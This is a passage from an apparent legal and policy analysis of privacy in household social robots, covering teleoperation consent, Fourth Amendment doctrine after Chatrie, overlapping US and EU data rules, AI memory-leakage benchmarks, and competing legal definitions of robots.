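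Besides blurring people and setting "no go" zones, 1X has promised that operators need the owner's approval, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* likewise reports that operators take over only on request. A statement in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* adds that the company doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Ynetnews, however, reported that customers must consent to teleoperation. These accounts are consistent only if the opt-out covers later use of the recordings but not what an operator sees during a chore, which buyers should not have to work out from press reports.

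All these safeguards depend on the owner. If she approves a session from her office, her teenage son may be at home with a stranger looking through the robot's cameras. BGR notes that defenders of teleoperation compare the operator to a housekeeper or a plumber, whom people also let into their homes. The comparison is fair for the owner, but her son can see a housekeeper, knows which room she is in and can ask her to come back later. He may not know that an operator is there. A robot could tell the people in the room that an operator is about to connect and wait a minute for objections, which would cost the company very little.

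Privacy policies have not informed even the buyer well. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of the policies of eight companies that sold consumer robots, from vacuums to humanoids. The researchers scored each policy from 0 to 3 on eight privacy principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, for a maximum of 24. Dyson scored highest, with 14, and Ecovacs lowest, with 6.

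Six of the eight companies scored zero on limiting the data they collected, usually because customers had to accept the whole policy or do without the robot and could not agree to some features and refuse others. None of the policies identified the other companies that would receive the data. Some promised to keep data only "for as long as is necessary". The researchers had started with 15 companies, but five had no public privacy policy and two had one only for their website. One of those two, Intuition Robotics, has since published a detailed policy for ElliQ.

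These scores measure how clearly a company describes its practices, not how good those practices are, and some of the companies have since closed or changed hands. Dyson's top-scoring policy was also the longest, at 6,658 words, so it may have been the one customers were least likely to finish. Guests have no reason to look up the policy of a robot they didn't buy.

### The police

The third-party doctrine, an exception to the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, lets American police see shared data without a warrant. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979. Kaminski warned in 2015 that it could cover most of what a household robot sends to its maker. She also thought the statutes restricting police access to stored communications probably did not apply to most of that data.

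The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine twice. *Carpenter* (2018) protected a week of phone location records. *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026) went further. After a credit union robbery in Virginia, police had used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for phones within 150 meters. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining such data is a search even if it covers only a couple of hours and the user chose to turn on location tracking. It left the validity of the warrant to the lower court.

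The ruling concerns phones, but part of its reasoning fits robots well. The majority compared location history to emails, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as her own even when a company stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will be more likely to protect other data the more users treat it as their own, or the more it reveals about their personal activities. A user would probably treat a companion robot's memory of two years of conversations as her own, and it would reveal a lot about her personal activities.

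A prosecutor would reply that people can live without a social robot, whereas the Court called location data "the automatic price of conventional cell-phone usage" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*). The best answer is that the Court also refused to decide the question feature by feature, or by how many people use a service, though it was discussing features of phones, which almost everyone carries.

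Commentators disagree about how much of the old doctrine survives. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* says it no longer applies to sensitive data that people entrust to digital services. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the ruling narrow and says the scope of the exception remains unsettled. The lawyer Fallon contrasts the ruling with *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Recordings from inside a home are among the data most likely to be protected, because the Court has long protected the home more than any other place. Records of when the robot was switched on have a weaker claim to protection.

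The reasoning in *Chatrie* helps a guest much less than an owner, because a guest can hardly claim that the memory of her host's robot is her own diary. Her rights inside someone else's home are also uncertain. In *Minnesota v. Carter* (1998), an officer looked through the blinds of an apartment and saw two visitors packaging cocaine. The Court rejected a claim by the two men, who had been there for only a few hours, although several justices suggested that ordinary social guests deserve more protection.

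Police can also sometimes get a robot's data without a warrant. Just Security notes that *Chatrie* does not address whether they can buy data from brokers. An owner can also hand over her robot's recordings voluntarily, including recordings of people who would have objected. Under *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), police without a warrant cannot rely on one resident's consent to enter a shared home if another resident is at the door and refuses. It is not clear that a resident has a similar veto over recordings that another resident already controls.

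In the best-known case about a talking device, prosecutors charged James Bates with murder after a friend died in the hot tub at his Arkansas home in 2015. They asked Amazon for recordings from Bates's Echo speaker. Amazon resisted, arguing that the First Amendment protected both what people said to the speaker and its replies. According to The Ambient's *Ok Google, whodunnit?*, Bates volunteered the data in 2017 before a judge could rule, and prosecutors dropped the charge later that year. The case therefore set no precedent on what police need before they can obtain such recordings.

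Data is harder for police to obtain if it stays on the owner's device. Google moved users' location histories onto their phones in 2025 and says it can no longer comply with warrants like the one in *Chatrie*, according to Just Security. If a robot's recordings never leave its memory, police generally have to seize the robot to get them, which normally requires a warrant and is hard to do without the owner noticing. That protection supports the Wisconsin households' preference for local storage.

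### Robots and fixed cameras

There is a good argument that none of this is new. Ryneš had a fixed camera, Bates had a speaker and the Taiwanese husband had a vacuum. The buyer of an indoor security camera also accepts its terms alone, and the camera films guests who never agreed. Even a simpler device can reveal a lot. In Bates's case, Arkansas prosecutors relied on a smart water meter that showed 140 gallons used between one and three in the morning, and they suspected that he had been hosing down the patio. A law that protected people only from robots would not have helped anyone in these cases.

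The opposing argument is that a fixed camera gives people a rough kind of choice, which they lose when the camera can follow them into the next room. People rarely sign anything to consent to a fixed camera, but they can see where it is. A family can decide once whether it belongs in the hallway, and a guest who dislikes it can sit somewhere else. Several Wisconsin participants also minded the robot's presence when it wasn't recording. One woman said it would be "kind of weird" to have it in the room while she was watching a movie and wanted to be alone.

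Police might also try to use a robot with hands to search a home. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagines police taking a warrant to 1X's office and ordering an operator to search a customer's wallet while she is out shopping. Nobody has reported such an order, but an American court has considered a similar use of a car. In 2003 a federal appeals court refused to let the FBI use a car's built-in assistance system to eavesdrop on the people inside, because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working for its customer. A humanoid could finish searching an empty house before its owner came home, so that objection might not apply.

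A robot's recording therefore differs from a fixed camera's only in degree, though the difference is large. A robot can also let someone miles away physically search a home, which a fixed camera cannot do at all. Both differences come from movement and hands, not from conversation, so a vacuum with a camera shares the first and an industrial humanoid could share both.

A robot's social behavior matters mainly when people want to withdraw their consent. Some of the Wisconsin participants ruled out dismissing the robot with a wave because waving a person away would feel rude. One woman, who names her cars, expected to feel bad about turning the robot off. Few people would feel that way about unplugging a security camera. But the participants were predicting their reactions after an hour or two in a lab, and Li and colleagues did not test whether anyone would leave a robot running out of politeness.

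## How one device falls under many rules at once

Even if everyone in a home agrees to have a robot, its maker must work out which rules apply to it. Many privacy rules depend on a product's purpose, the kind of company that supplies it, or the age of its user. A pill dispenser has one purpose and usually one user, so its maker can work out which rules apply before the first sale. Bell and colleagues think a single social robot could replace many of the separate gadgets in a home. The purpose and user of such a robot change several times a day.

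Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, traced part of the difficulty to the home. A hospital is for treatment and a classroom is for teaching, but a living room can be a sickroom in the morning and host a party at night. In one of their hypothetical cases, a dying man has a pet-like robot to relieve stress. After he goes to bed, his children discuss clearing out his house, and one of them accidentally switches the robot on by stroking it. The next day, the robot brings up the subject with him. Rules on what companies do with data offer little help here, because this can happen without anyone outside the family learning anything.

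### Four tasks in one day

Suppose a family buys a robot in a shop. In one day it reminds the grandmother to take her pills, teaches her nine-year-old granddaughter fractions, recognizes a visitor's face, and talks with the girl's father, who has been lonely since his divorce.

The table's entries apply when the data reach the maker's servers. "Gap" means no specific rule applies, although the American ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers all four tasks. "Conflict" means the robot may have to collect data before it can determine whether it is allowed to.

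| Time | Data | American rule | European rule | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | Pills taken and missed | Gap in federal health privacy law; Washington State requires consent for extra uses | Explicit consent in most cases (GDPR) | US: FTC, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs in Washington. EU: data protection authority |
| 4 p.m. | Child's voice, answers and mistakes | Parental consent (COPPA). Conflict: the robot must hear the girl to learn that she is a child | Parental consent if the company relies on consent (GDPR). Same conflict | US: FTC, state attorneys general. EU: data protection authority |
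| 6 p.m. | Visitor's face template | Gap in federal law; Illinois requires written consent. Conflict: the robot must scan his face to learn who he is | Explicit consent (GDPR). Same conflict | US: FTC, private plaintiffs in Illinois. EU: data protection authority |
| 11 p.m. | Confidences and tone of voice | Gap in federal law on companionship; California requires a suicide protocol | Legal ground for the data (GDPR); disclosure of AI (AI Act) | US: FTC, private plaintiffs in California. EU: data protection and AI authorities |

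A different supplier would change the first two rows. If the grandmother's hospital provided the robot, HIPAA would probably cover the pill record, and the Department of Health and Human Services would enforce it. If the girl's school provided it, a federal law on education records might apply. Sedenberg and colleagues imagine a woman with early Alzheimer's disease who uses a memory robot in a medical study and buys one when the study ends. Federal health privacy law no longer protects her data, so the data end up with brokers, and she can't switch her life insurance. Washington's health data law would now make this harder, but it could still happen in many states.

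Medical device law does little to protect the privacy of a robot's user. Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, is a Class II medical device in the United States, but Sedenberg and colleagues point out that this status mostly concerns labeling and recalls. It doesn't restrict how a company uses or stores the data the robot collects.

Europe has fewer gaps because the GDPR applies to all four tasks, but some European rules also depend on the setting. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from faces or voices in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that detects a girl's frustration with fractions from her face is therefore generally illegal in her classroom but legal at home.

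American regulators have partly dealt with the four o'clock conflict. Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026) reports that on 25 February the FTC promised not to enforce the children's privacy rule against companies that collect data solely to check a user's age. The promise covers only services for general or mixed audiences, and companies must delete the data promptly, use it for nothing else and choose a reasonably accurate method. A company that keeps the girl's voiceprint so that its robot can greet her tomorrow would not qualify. The promise also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so a company whose robot estimates age by scanning faces in Chicago could satisfy the FTC and still violate Illinois law.

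At six o'clock, the visitor's legal position depends on where the robot stores his face template. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court ruled that Apple had not collected fingerprints and face scans that stayed on its customers' devices. If the template never leaves the robot, the visitor may have no claim against its maker in Illinois, just as he may have none under the GDPR.

A family with a separate pill dispenser, tutoring app, doorbell camera and chatbot would face many of the same gaps, but the maker of each product knows roughly what it is for. The robot's software has to work out who is speaking and why, using the data that the rules restrict.

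### How joined records identify one person

Suppose six people live in the house: the grandmother, the father, his daughters aged nineteen and nine, and the girls' aunt and uncle. They don't have a robot yet, but their gadgets record three events over one night and the next morning.

| Record | People it fits |
|---|---|
| The upstairs bathroom light came on four times in the night | Father, elder daughter, aunt, uncle |
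| A woman's voice took wine off the shopping list | Grandmother, elder daughter, aunt |
| Two people left the house before eight instead of the usual three | Father, elder daughter, younger daughter |

One record fits four people and the other two fit three each, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to match the events to members of the household. Only the elder daughter fits all three records, so a company that held them all and assumed that one person caused all three events would pick her.

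That assumption could easily be wrong. The uncle may have had a bad stomach, the aunt may be trying to save money, and the father may have overslept. If a robot recognized the elder daughter's face outside the bathroom, her voice in the kitchen and her face again at nine, it could reduce the 36 possibilities to one as it recorded the events.

Separate gadgets protect people's privacy less if one company sells them all. Amazon sells both smart speakers and doorbell cameras, and could link their records through a customer's account. It would still have to work out which household member each record described.

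A robot can also attribute data to the wrong person. Sedenberg and colleagues warn that a therapeutic robot might record a visitor's data under the patient's name. This could interfere with the patient's treatment and expose sensitive information about the visitor.

### What harmless readings reveal together

The elder daughter's records might suggest that she is pregnant, although none of them mentions health. Sedenberg and colleagues call such inferences "category-jumping" because they draw a medical conclusion from non-medical data. One woman Bell and colleagues interviewed found it "a little bit creepy" that Google knew things she had never told it. She expected a robot to infer even more, since it would have more information.

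European law deals fairly well with the inference itself. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact count as sensitive. The case concerned published declarations that could disclose a person's sexual orientation by naming their partner. By the same reasoning, a note that the elder daughter is probably pregnant is health data, and the company needs her explicit consent or another exception to keep it.

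It is harder to say when that protection begins. When she took wine off the list, neither she nor the company had a reason to think about consent for health data. But if the law treated the shopping list as health data from the start because it might later be combined with other information, almost everything a robot records would count as health data.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested whether software with a long-term memory reveals such connections unprompted. They wrote 288 invented histories in which a sensitive fact could be inferred only by combining several conversations. In their example, a user mentions the date of an appointment, then a booking code, and later finds a directory entry showing that the code stands for counseling at a particular clinic. The researchers then gave the software an ordinary task that didn't require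 the sensitive fact and told it not to volunteer private facts it didn't need. Depending on which of six memory systems it used, the software stated the full connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. It did so in 22.9% of cases when it had the complete history in view.

These figures come from a small language model that completed few of the tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often a good robot would make this mistake. The study's finding about filters is more useful. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that removing clues that linked records could change whether the software stated the full connection, even though every sensitive detail they checked for was still visible. A maker that only screens individual records for sensitive words therefore can't rule out this kind of disclosure.

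A wrong inference about someone's mood can harm them even if the data stays secret. Sedenberg and colleagues describe a woman recovering from depression who takes a break from her therapist but keeps using a therapeutic robot. She is getting better, but the robot reads her face and tells her that she isn't. Her therapist could have explained that such readings are often mistaken.

The robot's intended use determines whether a medical regulator would check its accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) quotes the statutory definition of a medical device, which includes products intended for diagnosing disease. A robot whose maker advertises that it detects depression would probably qualify, but one that tells a joke when its owner sounds sad probably would not, even if it used the same software.

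### One place for all the settings

Bell and colleagues also suggest that an all-in-one robot could reduce privacy fatigue, the weariness of people who have come to believe that they can't effectively manage their private information. One interviewee found it "so terrifying" to think about everything Meta, Apple and Google know, but accepted it as part of the "social contract" with those companies. A robot that replaced a dozen gadgets would spare its owner their separate settings menus. If the owner kept the other gadgets, the robot could manage their settings.

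This is plausible, but Bell and colleagues did not test it. One device may also need many settings. If each of the six people in the house could set all six features of the study's imaginary robot separately for each of the four tasks, the household would have 144 choices to make. Good defaults would spare them most of these choices, but a tired owner could also accept everything for the whole house at once.

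Privacy settings don't remove every objection either. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a reminder robot that had privacy switches and processed as much data locally as possible. The researchers agreed with each family on where it could go. Some participants still found it intrusive.

The law could offer people central settings without encouraging them to buy a robot. California already requires companies to honor a browser signal that opts a user out of the sale of her data. A similar signal for the home could give every connected device the same instructions about recording, storage and training.

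### Applying the strictest rule to everything

One remedy for overlapping rules is to have the robot follow the strictest of them at all times. It would treat every remark as health data and every speaker as a child, so its maker would not need to work out which rule applied at a given moment.

No rule is the strictest in every respect. HIPAA generally lets a hospital share a patient's records for treatment without asking her, whereas COPPA requires a parent's consent, which makes no sense for an adult. Rules on storage can also conflict. The AI Act's high-risk duties will require makers of emotion-reading robots to keep certain logs for at least six months, while the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The AI Act lets data protection law prevail here, but a legislature that wanted one strict standard would have to resolve many such differences.

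Strict rules would also make the robot less useful. The father might have to prove his age before discussing his divorce, and the visitor might have to sign a form at the door. *HEAMS* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI assistants, gives some idea of the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. An assistant with no memory revealed only 1.2% of the details it should have withheld, but it was helpful in just 34% of tasks. With all the information in view, it was helpful in 95% of tasks but revealed 51% of those details.

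Strict rules work better where they take little away from the user. A ban on selling recordings, or on training with them without separate consent, could apply to all four tasks without making the robot worse at any of them.

### Separating the data by function

A maker could instead keep the pill record, the homework and the father's conversations in separate stores, each with its own rules. American medical device law already treats products with several functions in a similar way. The FDA defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, so a product that stores, transfers and analyzes data has three. If only one function meets the definition of a medical device, the agency may not regulate the product's other software as a device, but it may check whether that software makes the medical function less safe or effective. RAPS's *FDA issues final guidance* reports the agency's view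 that separating functions in the design can improve risk control, especially in cybersecurity.

A privacy law could likewise apply health rules to the reminders and children's rules to the lessons, then check what information passes between the two. But people change the subject, and if the girl mentions during a lesson that her grandmother forgot her pills, the robot has to interpret the remark before it can decide where to store it. Strict separation could also stop the robot from responding to the remark by checking on the grandmother.

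Tests of AI assistants show that restricting access to data can make them less useful. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants shared by several people, in settings that included invented households. With GPT-5.4, adding information about who was asking and what they could see reduced access failures from 19.0% to 14.7%, but the share of legitimate requests answered properly also fell, from 51.1% to 39.1%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failures rose slightly, from 19.0% to 19.6%, and proper answers fell from 58.2% to 41.3%. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing data between users in simulated workplaces reduced leaks largely because the assistants shared less information of any kind.

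Other methods reduce helpfulness less. In *HEAMS*, telling one memory system to recall only what a task needed cut the share of details it wrongly revealed from 35.3% to 16.7%, while helpful answers fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. Training can also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had wrongly revealed about 26% of details at some point by the end of 48 tasks, while a specially trained version stayed below 5%. Makers can probably improve on today's results, but a law requiring perfect separation would be unrealistic.

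Separating functions does not keep one person's secrets from another. About half of participants in Bell and colleagues' study worried that a shared robot would reveal their data to other users. Where the robot speaks also matters. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a caregiver objected to a robot discussing family or health in the hallway, where other people might hear.

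*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment by having AI models control a household robot in a simulation. In one episode, a man asks the robot to hide a wedding slideshow from his fiancée. When she asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. The models' pass rates averaged 87% for remembering people's preferences and histories, but between 63% and 68% on the three weakest skills, which included judging whom to tell what and tracking what each person knew. The results suggest that a robot can remember personal information well and still disclose it to the wrong person, though they may not carry over to real families because the residents were simulated.

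### Naming a lead regulator

A third remedy would leave the rules as they are and put one authority in charge of coordinating them. Makers could ask that authority which rules applied, and families could send it all their complaints.

It can be difficult even to find the responsible company. Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?* describes a security researcher's attempt to learn what guide robots at Incheon airport in South Korea recorded when passengers scanned their boarding passes. News articles identified LG as the developer, but the researcher found no privacy policy for the robots on LG's or the airport's website. A lead regulator could require companies to publish one and to name the organization responsible.

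Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several member states already deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. This is convenient for companies, but it put Ireland in charge of many of the largest American technology firms, and critics have long complained about slow decisions. A lead regulator for robots could cause similar delays. It would also need unusually broad expertise, since the FTC doesn't normally evaluate medical products and the FDA doesn't police the sale of personal data.

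A lead regulator also couldn't enforce a rule that doesn't exist or take over private lawsuits. The litigator on Mondaq imagines a robot that cuts a child's face. During the injury case, the family's lawyers discover that the robot also filmed her bedroom, scanned her face without parental consent and sent maps of the home to its maker. The accident then leads to both product safety and privacy claims, which need different evidence and experts. Insurance may be divided the same way. A homeowner's policy might cover a visitor's injury but probably not the unauthorized collection of his data, while most cyber policies exclude bodily injury.

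An easier option is for agencies to coordinate their advice. The FTC, the FDA and the Department of Health and Human Services offer an online questionnaire that helps health app developers find out which federal laws may apply to them. The agencies could extend it to household robots without new legislation, but doing so would not close any gaps in the law.

### The smartphone precedent

The law already handles one device that does many things, the cell phone. In *Riley v. California* (2014), reproduced by MSU Libraries, the Supreme Court called the term "cell phone" misleading, since many phones are small computers that people could just as easily call cameras or video players. Phones also raise the problem of data linkage because, according to the official summary on FindLaw, they gather many kinds of information that reveal much more together than any single record does. The Court therefore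 held, without needing a special statute on smartphones, that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested.

Consumer privacy law mostly applies to phones app by app. HIPAA can cover a hospital's app, while COPPA covers a children's game on the same phone. The operating system helps by keeping each app's data largely separate and asking the user before an app can use the camera or microphone. This arrangement is far from perfect, but it shows that different rules can apply to different functions of a single device.

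A social robot has weaker boundaries between its functions than a phone does. Someone who opens a banking app on a phone has made the purpose fairly clear, and the app usually comes from a different company than the phone's games. A robot uses one voice and often one memory for everything, and several people share the robot. AI assistants that work across apps weaken the boundaries on phones too, so a duty to separate data by function should cover both phones and robots.

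## Whether the law can say what a social robot is

A duty to separate data could cover both phones and robots, but a separate legal category for social robots needs a boundary that leaves phones out. A company must be able to tell whether its product is a social robot before selling it, and an inspector must be able to check the answer. Several definitions of robots already exist. Most serve purposes other than privacy, but they show which boundaries are easy to draw.

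### Definitions in use

The research definition of a social robot requires a body, conversation and social behavior, but what counts as a body is not entirely clear. If a toymaker sews a phone with a chatbot into a plush bear, the result is probably a social robot. The designers' intent is also part of the definition, so the outcome of a dispute could depend on the maker's plans and advertising.

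Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* defines an "anthropomorphic robot" as one that people think behaves as if it had human-like characteristics. This comes close to the reason social robots worry people, but a maker can't tell from the robot alone whether it meets the definition, because that depends on the user. A legislature could refer to a typical user instead, much as American law on deception refers to reasonable consumers, but makers would then need user studies to learn which rules applied to them.

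Engineers use a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). It defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" in moving around, handling things or positioning them. Autonomy means performing tasks based on sensing, without human intervention. A robot need not be able to converse. A machine that a person steers from a distance may count only as a "robotic device". The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), notes that a mobile robot can have remote control as well as autonomy, so NEO would still be a robot when a 1X employee took over. The draft defines a humanoid as a robot that looks and moves like a human, but its general terms do not include "social robot".

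China's August 2026 draft describes humanoids as robots with human-like form and capabilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*. A humanoid that never talks could meet that description.

### American measures against Chinese robots

In the United States, the newest definitions come from national security policy. U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative John Moolenaar introduced on 3 June, deals with humanoid and four-legged robots from companies tied to "countries of concern". A national security agency would have a year to decide whether they pose an unacceptable risk. If it missed the deadline, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to put all of them on its Covered List, which keeps new equipment off the American market. The bill defines such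 a robot as a machine that uses "2 or 4 articulated limbs" to move on the ground and operates at a distance from a human. This excludes a humanoid torso on wheels and a robot with six legs.

The *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has a much wider definition. It covers any mechanical device that can move on the ground, whether on legs, wheels or tracks, and operates at a distance from its operator. But it restricts only federal agencies and the use of federal money, so a family could still buy a Chinese robot.

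Neither bill is law. The American Security Robotics Act has not left committee. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) describes a July House hearing on the GUARD Act, and on July 22 the House passed an annual defense bill that contains part of that act. Accounts of this part differ. House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) describes it as requiring the Pentagon to start determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, while Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* describes it as banning Pentagon purchases of humanoids. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with one from a Senate committee.

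The administration moved faster. On 28 July, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List, with immediate effect. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sets out the definition's four tests:

- the device can move or navigate on the ground
- it operates at a distance from a human, on commands or in response to sensor data
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any dock
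- it has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection

The FCC's robot ban excludes fixed robots and medical devices, among other things. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* reports that an FCC official confirmed that robot vacuums meet the ban's definition. The United States therefore already has a separate legal category for mobile robots, though that category places no duties on makers over how they handle customers' data.

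Privacy played some part in the decision, since the government relied partly on a security flaw that had exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). But the rule exempts a robot built in the United States if American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The rule could therefore treat two robots with identical cameras and privacy policies differently because of the price of their motors. That makes little sense as privacy policy, though it may be reasonable as supply-chain policy.

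### Six hard cases

The table applies these definitions to six devices. "Wrongly" means wrongly for a law on social robots, though most of the drafters were not writing such a law. That law should cover the display and the toy, which has no motors, because both hold continuing conversations and remember their users, much as ElliQ does. It should not cover the other four, which either don't converse themselves or have no body of their own. The table ignores where each device comes from.

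| Device | Research definition | ISO "robot" | Chinese draft | GUARD Act | FCC rule and American Security Robotics Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum with a camera | Out | Wrongly in | Out | Out | Wrongly in |
| Smart display that turns to face the speaker | Unclear | Probably in | Wrongly out | Wrongly out | Wrongly out |
| Talking plush toy | In | Wrongly out | Wrongly out | Wrongly out | Wrongly out |
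| Humanoid that does chores but does not converse | Out | Wrongly in | Wrongly in | Wrongly in if it walks | Wrongly in |
| Telepresence robot (a screen on wheels for a distant caller) | Out | Unclear | Out | Out | Wrongly in |
| Chatbot in smart glasses | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |

The research definition does best on this test, but the test favors it because both start from the same idea of a social robot. Its only doubtful case is the display, which turns towards someone who speaks. That is social behavior, but the maker could describe it as a way to keep the screen readable.

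The research definition has a more serious problem for privacy, because the four devices it leaves out can all carry a camera from room to room, and the glasses can also pick up what their wearer says in confidence. A law that used this definition would identify social robots fairly accurately but miss most of the moving cameras in this list.

The two broad American definitions misclassify five of the six cases for this purpose because they depend on movement. Relying on movement also makes them easy to apply, since an inspector can see whether a machine travels across the floor, and can weigh it. An inspector has no comparable way to measure whether a machine acts as a social partner.

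### Definitions based on appearance

Richards, a law professor, and Smart, a roboticist, argue in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016) that lawyers understand new technology through metaphors and that a bad metaphor can lead to bad law. They most want to avoid the "Android Fallacy", the idea that robots are "just like people" and that humanoid robots differ meaningfully from other robots. They find this habit even in research labs, where people call cameras "eyes" and describe a robot as "scared" of an obstacle. They insist that robots are tools, but people find this harder to remember as robots become more autonomous, because the link between a command and the robot's action becomes harder to see.

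Their warning strengthens the objection to China's reliance on human shape, since a humanoid and a box on wheels collect the same data if they have the same sensors and software. *I, Robot?* (2024) finds that fiction similarly distorts the debate over whether robots could be legal persons, by leading people to imagine a human-level mind in a human-shaped body.

Users respond to a robot's appearance, and lawmakers can take account of that response without sharing it. A rule that a robot's camera must stop when its eyes close has to mention eyes, because the eyes mislead people, but a rule about how long a company keeps recordings has no such reason to mention them. The law should therefore refer to appearance only in the few duties that concern it, and leave it out of the definition that decides whether all the other duties apply.

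The GUARD Act's focus on legs is easier to defend. Michael Robbins, who heads an uncrewed-vehicle trade association, told the House hearing that the market for humanoid and four-legged robots was still new, and that restrictions would become harder as more of them entered the country. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* puts China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85%. Counting legs is a reasonable way to identify that market, though it would be a poor way to identify the machines people confide in.

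### Removing the face or the wheels

A maker could avoid each definition in a different way. It could avoid the GUARD Act by replacing the robot's legs with wheels, and the Chinese definition by making the robot look less human. Getting the robot and its dock down to 4.4 pounds would avoid the FCC's rule, and some desktop robots may already be that light. The research definition is harder to avoid by changing the hardware, because a robot can still talk without a face. The maker would be more likely to change the advertising and sell the robot as a cleaner that can also chat.

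Some of these changes serve the rule's purpose. If a company removes a robot's wheels to avoid a rule on roaming cameras, the camera no longer roams. The change is a problem when the removed part is unrelated to the duty. A company that removes the wheels to escape limits on storing conversations still has the conversations. This is a reason to tie each duty to the feature that causes the harm, because a company can then avoid the duty only by removing that feature.

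A company could also split the product by selling a wheeled body with no voice and offering the conversation through a phone app. American drafters have partly anticipated this. Both bills cover external devices that control the robot, and the FCC counts software that runs remotely. A law on social robots would need a similar provision treating a body and a conversation service as one product if a company offered them for use together.

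### Devices that become social after sale

A software update could turn a robot vacuum into a companion robot or bring a smart speaker under California's chatbot law. A law that classified products only at the time of sale would not account for these changes.

The FCC's rule shows that a law can also be too strict about updates. Since December 2025, equipment on the Covered List has been ineligible for the simplified procedures that companies use to change approved devices. Sidley notes that without special permission, a robot approved before the ban could not have received even a security patch. On the day of the ban, the FCC granted that permission until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers. A law on social robots should distinguish from the start between security fixes, which companies could make freely, and updates that let a device hold a continuing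 conversation, which would bring it into the category of social robots.

Hardware requirements make this harder. If the law required every social robot to have a lens cover and a physical microphone switch, a software update could not add them to a vacuum already sold. Legislators could require the parts in any device that might one day become social, but that would include most devices with a microphone and an internet connection, so social robots would no longer be a separate category. It would be better to forbid updates that add social features to devices without the parts. Makers could then decide at the design stage whether to keep the option open. Owners should be able to refuse the social features and still get security fixes.

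### A fixed definition, a points test or a list

A statutory definition lets companies know whether their products are covered, and only the legislature can change it. But it can become outdated. Nine years passed between the second and third editions of ISO's vocabulary (2012 and 2021), and legislatures may take just as long to update a definition. If a product must meet several conditions to be covered, as under the FCC's definition, a company can also escape it by designing the product to fail just one.

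A points test would make that harder. A legislature could, for example, give two points for holding a continuing conversation and one point for each of three other features, and count any product with at least four points as a social robot.

| Device | Conversation (2) | Face or gestures (1) | Memory of its user (1) | Motorized camera that travels (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion humanoid | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
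| Turning display | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Plush toy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chatbot in glasses | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Silent humanoid | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot vacuum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Telepresence robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The points test sorts all six hard cases correctly. If the maker of the companion humanoid removed its face or stopped it from traveling, the robot would still have four points and be covered. But the toymaker could avoid the rules by removing the toy's memory, which would leave it with three. Lowering the threshold to three would prevent that but would also cover the glasses. The weights are also arbitrary. They produce the right answers here because they were chosen to fit these devices, and no experiment has measured how much each feature adds to the risk. A points test might be good enough to decide which products need an assessment before sale, but it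 is a weak basis for a fine.

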